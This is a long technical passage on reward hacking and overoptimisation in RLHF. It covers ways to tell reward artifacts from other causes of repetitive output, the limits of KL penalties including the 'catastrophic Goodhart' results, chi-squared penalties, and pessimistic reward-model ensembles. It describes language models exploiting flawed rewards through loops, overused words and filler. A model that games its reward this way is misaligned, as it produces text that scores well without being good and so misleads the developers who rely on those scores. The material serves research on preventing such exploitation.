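The wrong label helped to produce repetitive text by rewarding 48 as an answer. The repetition came from a conflict between this memorised number and the model's working, not from a reward for repeating a high-scoring word. The labelling error was also a wrong answer to a mathematics problem rather than a pattern in people's preferences between texts. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

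### Telling a reward artifact from other causes

The most direct check is to score matched outputs with and without the suspect pattern, as OpenAI's audit did with outputs for the same task. Editing a single answer so that only the pattern changes would be a cleaner test, because the two versions would otherwise be equally playful. The developer should record both the average difference in score and how often it is positive. For a loop, the comparison should include versions with one copy of the repeated text and with many.

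This check can also show that a reward is not at fault, as in a small experiment with no learned reward model. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was a hand-written formula that deducted one point for every character above or below 20. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model began filling every answer with random numbers until it reached the 256-token limit. All eight answers then had the same length and score, so the model could learn nothing more from the reward.

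The collapse looks like unstable training rather than the exploitation of an inflated score, although the write-up calls it reward hacking. A nonsense string of 256 characters scores −236, while an ordinary summary of 120 characters would score −100. An observer who saw only the output could easily have blamed the reward.

Tracking the pattern's frequency through training can also provide evidence about its cause. If a reward causes the pattern, it should become more common while the policy trains on that reward and mostly level off when the developer removes the reward. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the share of responses that contain a pattern and, separately, the share in which human judges find it unwarranted. Response length matters too, because a longer answer has more chances to include any given word. Outside observers also need to note the date and exact version, since a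 developer can change a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did.

The frequency of loops alone can be misleading, because reinforcement learning can encourage them under almost any reward. The developer should also give the reference model the same prompts with the same sampling settings. If it loops just as often, the reward is probably not the cause. Varying the settings also helps, because a loop that appears only under greedy decoding may come more from the decoding than from the reward. Hidden instructions can conceal a habit, as a repetition penalty can. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban on mentioning goblins, which lets users see what the model writes when that instruction is removed.

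Retraining without the suspect signal is the strongest test, if everything else stays the same. OpenAI changed the reward and the training data together, so if a later model mentioned goblins less often, it would be unclear which change had worked. Retraining would also have to start from a model that had never been trained on goblin-filled examples. One run may not be enough, because the translation policies that Pang and colleagues trained on the same labels overused different words in different runs.

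If the habit disappears across several such runs, the reward caused it. Tracing the habit back to the labels requires correcting or rebalancing them, then retraining both the reward model and the policy, as Singhal and colleagues did for length. Only the developer of a commercial model can normally do this.

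## What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

A KL penalty can limit the effect of label flaws that a developer doesn't suspect and so can't correct, because it applies to any drift from the reference model, whatever the cause. This helps if the reward model is more reliable on text that the reference model would plausibly write. The protection depends on the strength of the penalty, how much the flaw inflates the score, and how easily the reference model produces the flawed text.

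### The best policy under a penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which policy does best. Each answer contributes its reward minus β log(π(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)), and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

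$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub>(y)e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

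The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the higher score is accurate or inflated.

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 at some point in an answer, and the reward model scores the answer 0.5 points higher with that token there than with any other token. The table shows how often the best policy uses the token.

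| β | Factor e<sup>0.5/β</sup> | Share of answers with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.025 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare oddity into the usual output. The switch happens where the token is as probable as everything else combined. For a token with reference probability p and bonus b, that point is

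$$p \, e^{b/\beta} = 1 - p \quad \Rightarrow \quad \beta = \frac{b}{\log\frac{1-p}{p}} \approx \frac{b}{\log(1/p)}$$

which here is 0.5/9.21, or about 0.054. The threshold is proportional to the bonus but changes only slowly with rarity. A token a hundred times rarer would lower it by just a third, to 0.036, whereas a bonus of 2.94, the fitted value for a token that wins 95% of its pairs, would raise it to 0.32.

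A word that could fit in many places is also harder to keep out. If the token had a 0.0001 chance at each of 200 positions, and the bonus applied wherever it first appeared, about 2% of the reference model's answers would contain it and the threshold would be 0.13. A developer who doesn't know which words have inflated scores can't calculate these thresholds in advance. A very high β would be safe but would also suppress rare answers that deserve their high scores.

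### Entering a loop and staying in it

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty accrues along the way. The deduction at token t is approximately

$$\beta \left( \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)$$

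where x is the prompt and y<sub><t</sub> is the answer so far. The reference model's probability in this formula takes account of everything the policy has already written. If the policy has begun to repeat itself, the reference model may well expect more repetition, and further copies then cost very little.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. The token above has a reference probability of 0.0001 at its first appearance. Suppose the reference model then repeats it with probability 0.9. If a policy always inserts the token, the first copy adds log(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, to the KL divergence, and each later copy adds log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. Suppose also that each copy adds 0.5 points to the reward. The last column gives the β at which the best policy is as likely to write that many copies as to leave the token out, ignoring the divergence added by ending the loop.

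| Copies | Total cost in nats | Threshold β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 1.7 |

At β = 0.1, a single copy of the misplaced word adds 0.5 points of reward but incurs a penalty of 0.92, so inserting it lowers the net score. Ten copies in a row add 5 points and incur a penalty of only 1.02. A penalty strong enough to prevent the single misplaced word would therefore still allow the repetition.

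The reference model's tendency to repeat probably builds up over several copies, as Xu and colleagues measured. If its probability of continuing the repetition rose through 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% before reaching 90%, the first five copies would add a total of 13.8 nats of KL divergence. Entering the loop would then add more divergence than before, but staying in it would add no more.

The KL penalty would not stop repetition under a saturating reward either. After the first copy, a policy that continues exactly as the reference model would incurs no further penalty. If the reference model has a 90% chance of adding another copy after each one, that policy writes ten copies on average. Learning to stop after one copy would be penalised because it departs from the reference model.

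### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. In their reading, the reference model is a prior belief about what text to write, the factor e<sup>r/β</sup> is evidence from the reward model, and π* is the belief after taking that evidence into account. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update from the reference model to π* modest.

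They argue that the penalty prevents what they call distribution collapse, where the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Without the penalty, this would happen even if the reward model were perfect, because the objective would place no value on variety. With it, the best policy keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model could produce.

The Bayesian reading also shows how much weight a small β gives the labels. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a token with a bonus of 2.94 by 19. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 19<sup>10</sup>, or about six trillion, as if ten independent sources had each favoured the token by 19 to 1. But if all the labels share one bias, they are closer to a single source. Developers often rescale their rewards, so the same β can have different effects in different projects.

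Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not yet explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. However, if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula for π* gives exactly that relationship. The average reward rises by σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence.

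### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward model makes mistakes. They wrote the reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and found that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

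"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally writes an answer with an enormous score. The table compares an error whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ with one whose chance is e<sup>−t</sup>. In every case, the policy exceeds t just often enough to raise the average reward by at least 10 points.

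| Level t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with tail 1/t³ | KL with tail e<sup>−t</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same gain with almost no KL divergence by favouring rarer and more extreme answers, whereas with a light-tailed reward the KL divergence required stays near 10 nats. In the earlier formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite at every β, so π* does not exist.

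A second theorem extends the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, the average reward can grow without limit while quality stays no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Such a policy would write mostly ordinary answers rather than gibberish (9,999 in 10,000 in the second row of the table), but training would have achieved nothing useful.

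The theorems prove that such policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. They expect worse results when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then gain more by making its bad answers more extreme and letting the quality of the rest decline. Strictly speaking, a reward model with a length limit cannot be heavy-tailed, since it can score only finitely many texts. The theory still applies approximately if the model's scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

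They also produced repetitive text by deliberately adding an error to the reward. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, using a reward model as the measure of true quality and adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically toward a target divergence. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they contained "the" a very large number of times, and the reward passed one billion. Capping the reward, as many developers do, would have prevented this. The run shows that a KL penalty can fail to prevent repetition, but it does not show that human labels would produce such an extreme bonus.

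### Light tails and independence

The penalty works much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and even a weak one would then leave little risk of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, quality rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper bound. The formula for π* suggests why. The factor e<sup>(V+X)/β</sup> splits into e<sup>V/β</sup> times e<sup>X/β</sup>, so when quality V and error X are independent, the policy improves true quality just as much as it would with a perfect reward model. It also favours answers with high errors, but this does not reduce their quality.

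Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, have heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for the random strings, which were ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

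Samples rarely include extreme cases, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best string that they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chatbot's own text. The logarithm of its probability under the chatbot was −1,339.7, or roughly one chance in 10<sup>582</sup>. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain

$$0.01 \times (2.2377 + 0.3329) \approx 0.026$$

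points of reward, at a cost of

$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35$$

nats. Any β above about 0.002 would make the exchange a loss. (The paper prints a minus sign before 0.3329, but its result of 0.0257 requires an average of −0.3329.)

These measurements are reassuring about strings that are nearly impossible under the reference model, but less informative about loops. The search looked for high scores regardless of probability, while a policy under a KL penalty favours text that is both high-scoring and reasonably probable. Also, 16,000 samples would not reliably contain a loop that the chatbot writes once in 100,000 answers.

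A light tail also does not guarantee that a KL penalty will prevent repetition. In the invented loop above, the reference model's chance of reaching a given number of copies falls exponentially, which counts as light-tailed. But with an additive bonus of 0.5, each extra copy adds more reward than penalty whenever β is below 4.7, so the loop would keep growing until it reached the length limit.

### Why independence fails for artifacts

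An annotation artifact makes the reward model's error depend on the content of the text. When the model overvalues a word, each extra copy adds to the error and takes the place of something useful, so the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad. This link may be hard to see in ordinary samples, because an overvalued word often appears in good answers until the policy overuses it.

Kwa and colleagues recognise that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They suggest this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Alternatively, they say, the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

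The result does not hold under weaker assumptions. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but demanding ever higher scores still mostly selects mediocre answers with large errors, because those are far more common than excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the required score rises. The correct limit is 1, because a slightly better answer needs a slightly smaller error to pass, but quality stops improving in either case.

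Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study what happens when quality and error are related. If both follow a joint normal distribution and quality varies more than the error does, pursuing the proxy still improves quality. For a KL penalty, the formula for π* gives the exact change in average quality:

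$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, X)}{\beta}$$

If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, average quality changes by −0.5/β. Training then makes the text worse at every β, and the decline is larger when the penalty is weaker, even though neither quality nor the error has a heavy tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when quality is low. In this case, average quality falls to its minimum as the required score rises. An additive reward for loops would behave more like this than like the case where error is independent of quality, though neither example comes from measurements of a real reward model.

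### Whether training applies the intended penalty

The formula for π* describes the target of training, but a policy may not reach it. One reason is that the KL divergence depends on every possible answer, so training programs cannot compute it exactly for long answers and instead estimate it from answers sampled from the policy.

Two estimators of the KL divergence are common. K1 is the logarithm of π/π<sub>ref</sub> at each token. K3 adds π<sub>ref</sub>/π − 1 to K1, a term that averages zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy. Both estimators equal the KL divergence on average. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it directly to the loss, whose gradient is used to update the model. GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss.

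*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the KL divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy alters both the probabilities of the sampled answers and which answers it will sample next, but the gradient of a loss on fixed samples reflects only the first effect. When the K1 estimator is used in the loss, that gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty the developer sets with β adds noise to training without holding the policy back.

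K3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but for a single choice of token it penalises D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π), with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos prove that this leads to a different best policy. The swapped divergence weights each token by the reference model's probability, so it mainly penalises the policy for making common text much less likely and adds little penalty when a rare token becomes common. In the example with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a bonus of 0.5, the intended penalty at β = 0.1 would hold the token to 1.5% of answers, but the swapped one would allow 80%. Reducing the token's share to about 1% would take a β of 0.5.

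Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Correct direction on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

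At β = 0.05, Qwen did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training problems. Llama's larger gain was on mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise advises putting the penalty in the reward. Shah and colleagues used a program to check the answers in their experiments, so the results are not direct evidence about inflated scores. They do show that two projects reporting the same β may have applied very different penalties, and that the penalty itself can cause a collapse.

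These results assume the policy trains on answers it has just generated. Large training runs often use answers from a slightly older version of the policy, in which case none of the four combinations is exactly right. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) examines another estimator, half the square of the K1 term, which gives the correct gradient direction for a single token when placed in the loss. It also becomes biased on older answers, though generally less than K1 or K3.

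Some developers also reset the reference model to the current policy from time to time, which loosens the penalty. Each round of training to the optimum multiplies the probabilities by e<sup>r/β</sup> again, so *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that k rounds should be equivalent to one round at β/k. A second round at β = 0.1 would therefore take the token in the example from 1.5% of answers to 69%. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's score behaved as if β were lower. But true reward was considerably higher with resets than with a lower β, so the result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on its target.

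Another approach leaves the model unchanged and approximates π* when sampling answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) discusses soft best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference model and picks one at random with probability proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>. As n grows, the result approaches π*. With a modest n, soft best-of-n is safer than π* in the token example, because 100 draws would include the rare token only about 1% of the time, however low β is.

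The same paper proposes raising the reference model's probabilities to a power, and using a small set of prompts with trusted scores to choose both that power and the weight on the reward. If the reward model is misleading, its weight can fall to zero or below. The experiments cover multiple-choice science questions and mathematics, not open-ended writing. In long answers, a power above one could encourage loops, since it favours text to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

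### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it measures the wrong thing. What matters is how far the reward model's errors grow when the policy changes the mix of text, and a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, tracks this better:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y) \left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} - 1 \right)^2$$

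Huang and colleagues show that the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most about ε times the square root of 1 + D<sub>χ²</sub>, up to a constant. Here ε² is its average squared error on the reference model's answers, and D<sub>χ²</sub> is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model. In the token example, an error of 0.5 on one answer in 10,000 gives ε = 0.005, which looks negligible. When the token appears in 69% of answers, the average error is 0.34. The KL divergence is then only 5.7 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 2,400.

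The two penalties also limit the best policy differently. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty can let an answer become e<sup>R/β</sup> times as probable as before, while the chi-squared penalty allows a factor of about 1 + R/β. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.05, those factors are 22,026 and 11. The token would appear in about 0.1% of answers under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 69% under the KL penalty.

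A chi-squared penalty would also restrain the invented loop. With a reward of 0.5 points per copy and β = 0.1, only about 0.5% of the best policy's answers would contain the token, compared with nearly all of them under the KL penalty. Each additional copy adds a fixed amount to the factor by which the policy can raise an answer's probability under chi-squared, but multiplies that factor under KL.

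Huang and colleagues show how a KL penalty can fail when the preference data miss rare answers. In their example, one safe answer has a reward of 1/2, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but quite possibly neither appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse them. If the KL penalty's coefficient β is at or below 1/(2 log n), the policy can give the zero-reward rare answer at least about half the time. If β is larger, the policy stays too close to the reference model, which often gives other zero-reward answers. With a chi-squared penalty and a suitable β, the policy seldom gives the zero-reward rare answer and almost always gives the safe one.

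They put this idea into practice with χPO, a modified version of DPO that combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare the summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
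| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the variation between runs. χPO does better when training is too long or the penalty is too weak. This is partly because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, so a developer who had already tuned DPO well might gain little. χPO also got worse over four passes at β = 0.05. The experiment did not measure repetition.

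The chi-squared penalty limits good outputs as tightly as bad ones. In the example, an excellent answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts would also become only 11 times as common. Neither penalty discourages loops that the reference model already writes, because a policy that produces them at the same rate has not drifted from the reference model.

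## How pessimistic ensembles are meant to work

To build a pessimistic ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and lowers an answer's score when their scores for it differ. This is meant to discourage only the departures from the reference model that a reward model can't score reliably, whereas a KL penalty discourages every departure, good or bad. The ensemble can stop the policy from exploiting a mistake that one model makes. It helps much less with an annotation artifact, because all the models learn it from the same labels.

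### Where reward models should disagree

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the final layer, which outputs the score. Training should make the five models' scores similar where labels are plentiful, but the initial differences can persist where labels are missing.

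Suppose training changes only the final layer of each reward model, and one weight in that layer responds to repetition. If the two answers in each labelled pair are always equally repetitive, training never changes that weight. One model may keep a starting value of 0.3 and another −0.2, so their scores for a repetitive text move further apart as the repetition continues. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a sign that a text is unlike the training data. Its three reward models differ because each trains on pairs drawn at random with replacement (bootstrap resampling), so each training set omits some pairs and repeats others.

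Reward models built on the same base model still have much in common, so Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained language models from scratch with five different seeds and built reward models on each. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out preference labels. But two from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, so different reward models could fit the labels about equally well.

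### Three ways to combine the scores

Let R<sub>i</sub>(x, y) be the score that the i-th of k reward models gives to answer y for prompt x. The simplest combination is the mean:

$$R_{mean}(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y)$$

Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score:

$$R_{min}(x,y) = \min_i R_i(x,y)$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple λ of the variance between the models from the mean:

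$$R_{var}(x,y) = R_{mean}(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y) - R_{mean}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The invented scores below show how the rules differ. One model badly overrates the looping answer, and all five overrate the answer that exploits an artifact.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
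| Loop | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 | 1.30 | −0.3 | −1.49 |
| Shared artifact | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the looping answer above the sound one because a single score of 6.0 outweighs four low scores. Both pessimistic rules reverse that order. The answer with the shared artifact ranks first under every rule.

The variance penalty can reverse an outlier's effect as well as dilute it. Once one model's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point at λ = 0.5, raising it further lowers the combined score. A policy that gets better at exploiting that model alone then loses reward. A λ just under 0.05 would be enough to put the sound answer ahead of the loop here, but the right value depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

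### The guarantee and its price

The minimum has no λ to tune, and it comes with a simple guarantee. Coste and colleagues argue that it prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. Suppose that for every answer the lowest score is no higher than the true quality R*, and let y′ be the answer with the highest minimum. Then, for any other answer y,

$$R^*(y') \ge \min_i R_i(y') \ge \min_i R_i(y)$$

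For every answer the policy might find, at least one model in the ensemble must not overestimate it, though this can be a different model for each answer. The chosen answer can then be worse than the best one by at most the amount that the ensemble's lowest score underrates the best one.

Optimisation makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose each of five models has an independent 30% chance of badly overrating any given loop. All five would then overrate about one loop in 400, so a search through 12,500 loops would find about 30 such loops, and training would make them more common.

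When this caution is misplaced, the policy misses good answers. Suppose an excellent answer scores 3.0, 2.5, 3.2, 0.8 and 2.9. Its minimum of 0.8 puts it below the sound answer in the table, although the other four models score it at least 2.5. With a variance penalty at λ = 0.5, it scores 2.10 and stays ahead, but at λ = 2 it would fall behind. Unusual answers, good or bad, are the most likely to be marked down, because reward models have seen few like them.

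### Errors that all the models share

An annotation artifact can lead all the models in an ensemble to make the same error, because they all train on the labels that contain it and changing the seed does not remove it. Ensembles are therefore better suited to coverage gaps, where the models may differ by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that even there, the policy can move so far from the labelled text that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They found several such errors in real ensembles.

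Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much depends on this overlap. If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)$$

Disagreement here is the same variance between models that the penalty uses. The ensemble is worth as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. For five models with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

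| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the error left in the mean grows and the disagreement that should warn of it shrinks. Adding models helps little. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number would reduce error only as much as two independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all four share.

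Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. For example, the third answer in the earlier table may be an excellent answer worth 3.0 that all five models score about right, or a worthless one that they all overrate by three points. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation based on them gives the same result. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as ratings from careful human judges.

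Averaging more reward models does not remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models drawn at random from the same training process and a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty with weight β. As the number of models n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from training on the average of all possible such models, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. This is the intended result if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, the policy ends up optimal for the biased reward. Even without bias, the worst-case bound can be very loose when there are few models. With scores between −3 and 3 and β = 0.1, the constant multiplying 1/√n could be as high as 10<sup>27</sup>.

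Models that share an artifact may still disagree about its size, and that disagreement affects how well pessimism limits loops. Suppose five models add 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 points for each copy of a word. The minimum score then rises by 0.40 with every copy, so repeating the word endlessly scores highest. Under the variance rule at λ = 0.5, the score peaks at 100 copies, because the mean grows linearly with the number of copies while the variance grows with its square. If the bonuses were −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, with the same average, the minimum would fall with each copy and the variance rule would peak at three copies. Pessimism can therefore shorten a loop without removing the misplaced word that started it.

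### Putting the scores on a common scale

The pessimistic rules compare scores from different models, but Bradley-Terry training fixes each model's scores only up to a constant. That constant can differ between prompts because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the first model in the earlier example scores every answer to this prompt 6 points lower. It still prefers the loop by five points, as before, but the combined scores change:

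| Answer | Scores after the shift | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | −5.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | −0.16 | −5.0 | −3.09 |
| Loop | 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.3 | 0.07 |

The loop now ranks first under both pessimistic rules. The sound answer's lowest score comes from the model that overrates the loop. The order by mean score and the gap of 0.26 are unchanged, because the shift lowers both means equally. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that minima and medians are meaningless if the models' scores include different constants. Setting each model's overall average to zero would not fix this, since the constants can still vary from prompt to prompt.

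Their remedy is to add a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero. Training then maximises

$$E\left[\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}\right] - \eta\, E\left[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\right]$$

where y<sup>+</sup> is the preferred answer, y<sup>−</sup> is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, which would encourage large sums instead.) If a model gives a pair −5 and −6, the squared sum is 121. Adding 5.5 to both scores gives 0.5 and −0.5, which leaves the difference unchanged and brings the squared sum to zero. All the models train on the same pairs, so they learn the same zero point for each prompt, halfway between the two labelled answers. For new prompts, the zero points match only as well as the models generalise.

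Another method, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), subtracts a baseline from each model's scores, separately for each prompt, before taking the minimum. It computes the baseline from answers to that prompt outside the model's own share of the data.

### What the proofs assume about coverage

The case for pessimism comes from earlier work on learning from a fixed set of data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) explains the problem with a choice between options tried different numbers of times. Picking the option with the highest average result favours rarely tried options whose few results happened to be high. Suppose a good option has a true value of 0.5 and 10,000 trials, while 100 worthless options have one trial each, and every trial has random noise with a standard deviation of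 1. The highest average among the worthless options will be about 2.5, so one of them will almost always be picked instead of the good option.

A pessimistic rule could subtract three standard errors from each average. The good option's score would drop only to about 0.47, while a worthless option would need a result of nearly 3.5 to beat it. The chance that any of the 100 would get one that high is about 3%. The rule needs no more data on the worthless options, as long as there is plenty on the good one.

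Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for preference labels. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text and that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method considers every set of weights that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting set, and values a policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, this value is

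$$\hat{J}(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)\cdot\hat{\theta} \;-\; f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

Here φ<sub>π</sub> is the average of the features in the policy's answers, θ̂ is the best-fitting set of weights, and Σ measures how much the answers in labelled pairs differ in each feature. The factor f shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The deduction is large when the policy relies on features that rarely differed within a pair. The vector v is an anchor. Like the regulariser above, it is needed because the labels give no information about a feature that all the answers share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data for v.

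One of their examples has four answers. All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in a harmless second feature. The other is between B and C, which differ only in a first feature that lowers the true reward by one point. As in the three-answer example from *Iterative Data Smoothing*, the worse answer, B, may win this comparison by luck. Ordinary fitting then treats the harmful feature as an advantage, and the policy chooses A or B, each at least a point worse than the best answer, D. More comparisons between A and B would not correct this. The pessimistic method allows for B having won by luck, so its loss shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

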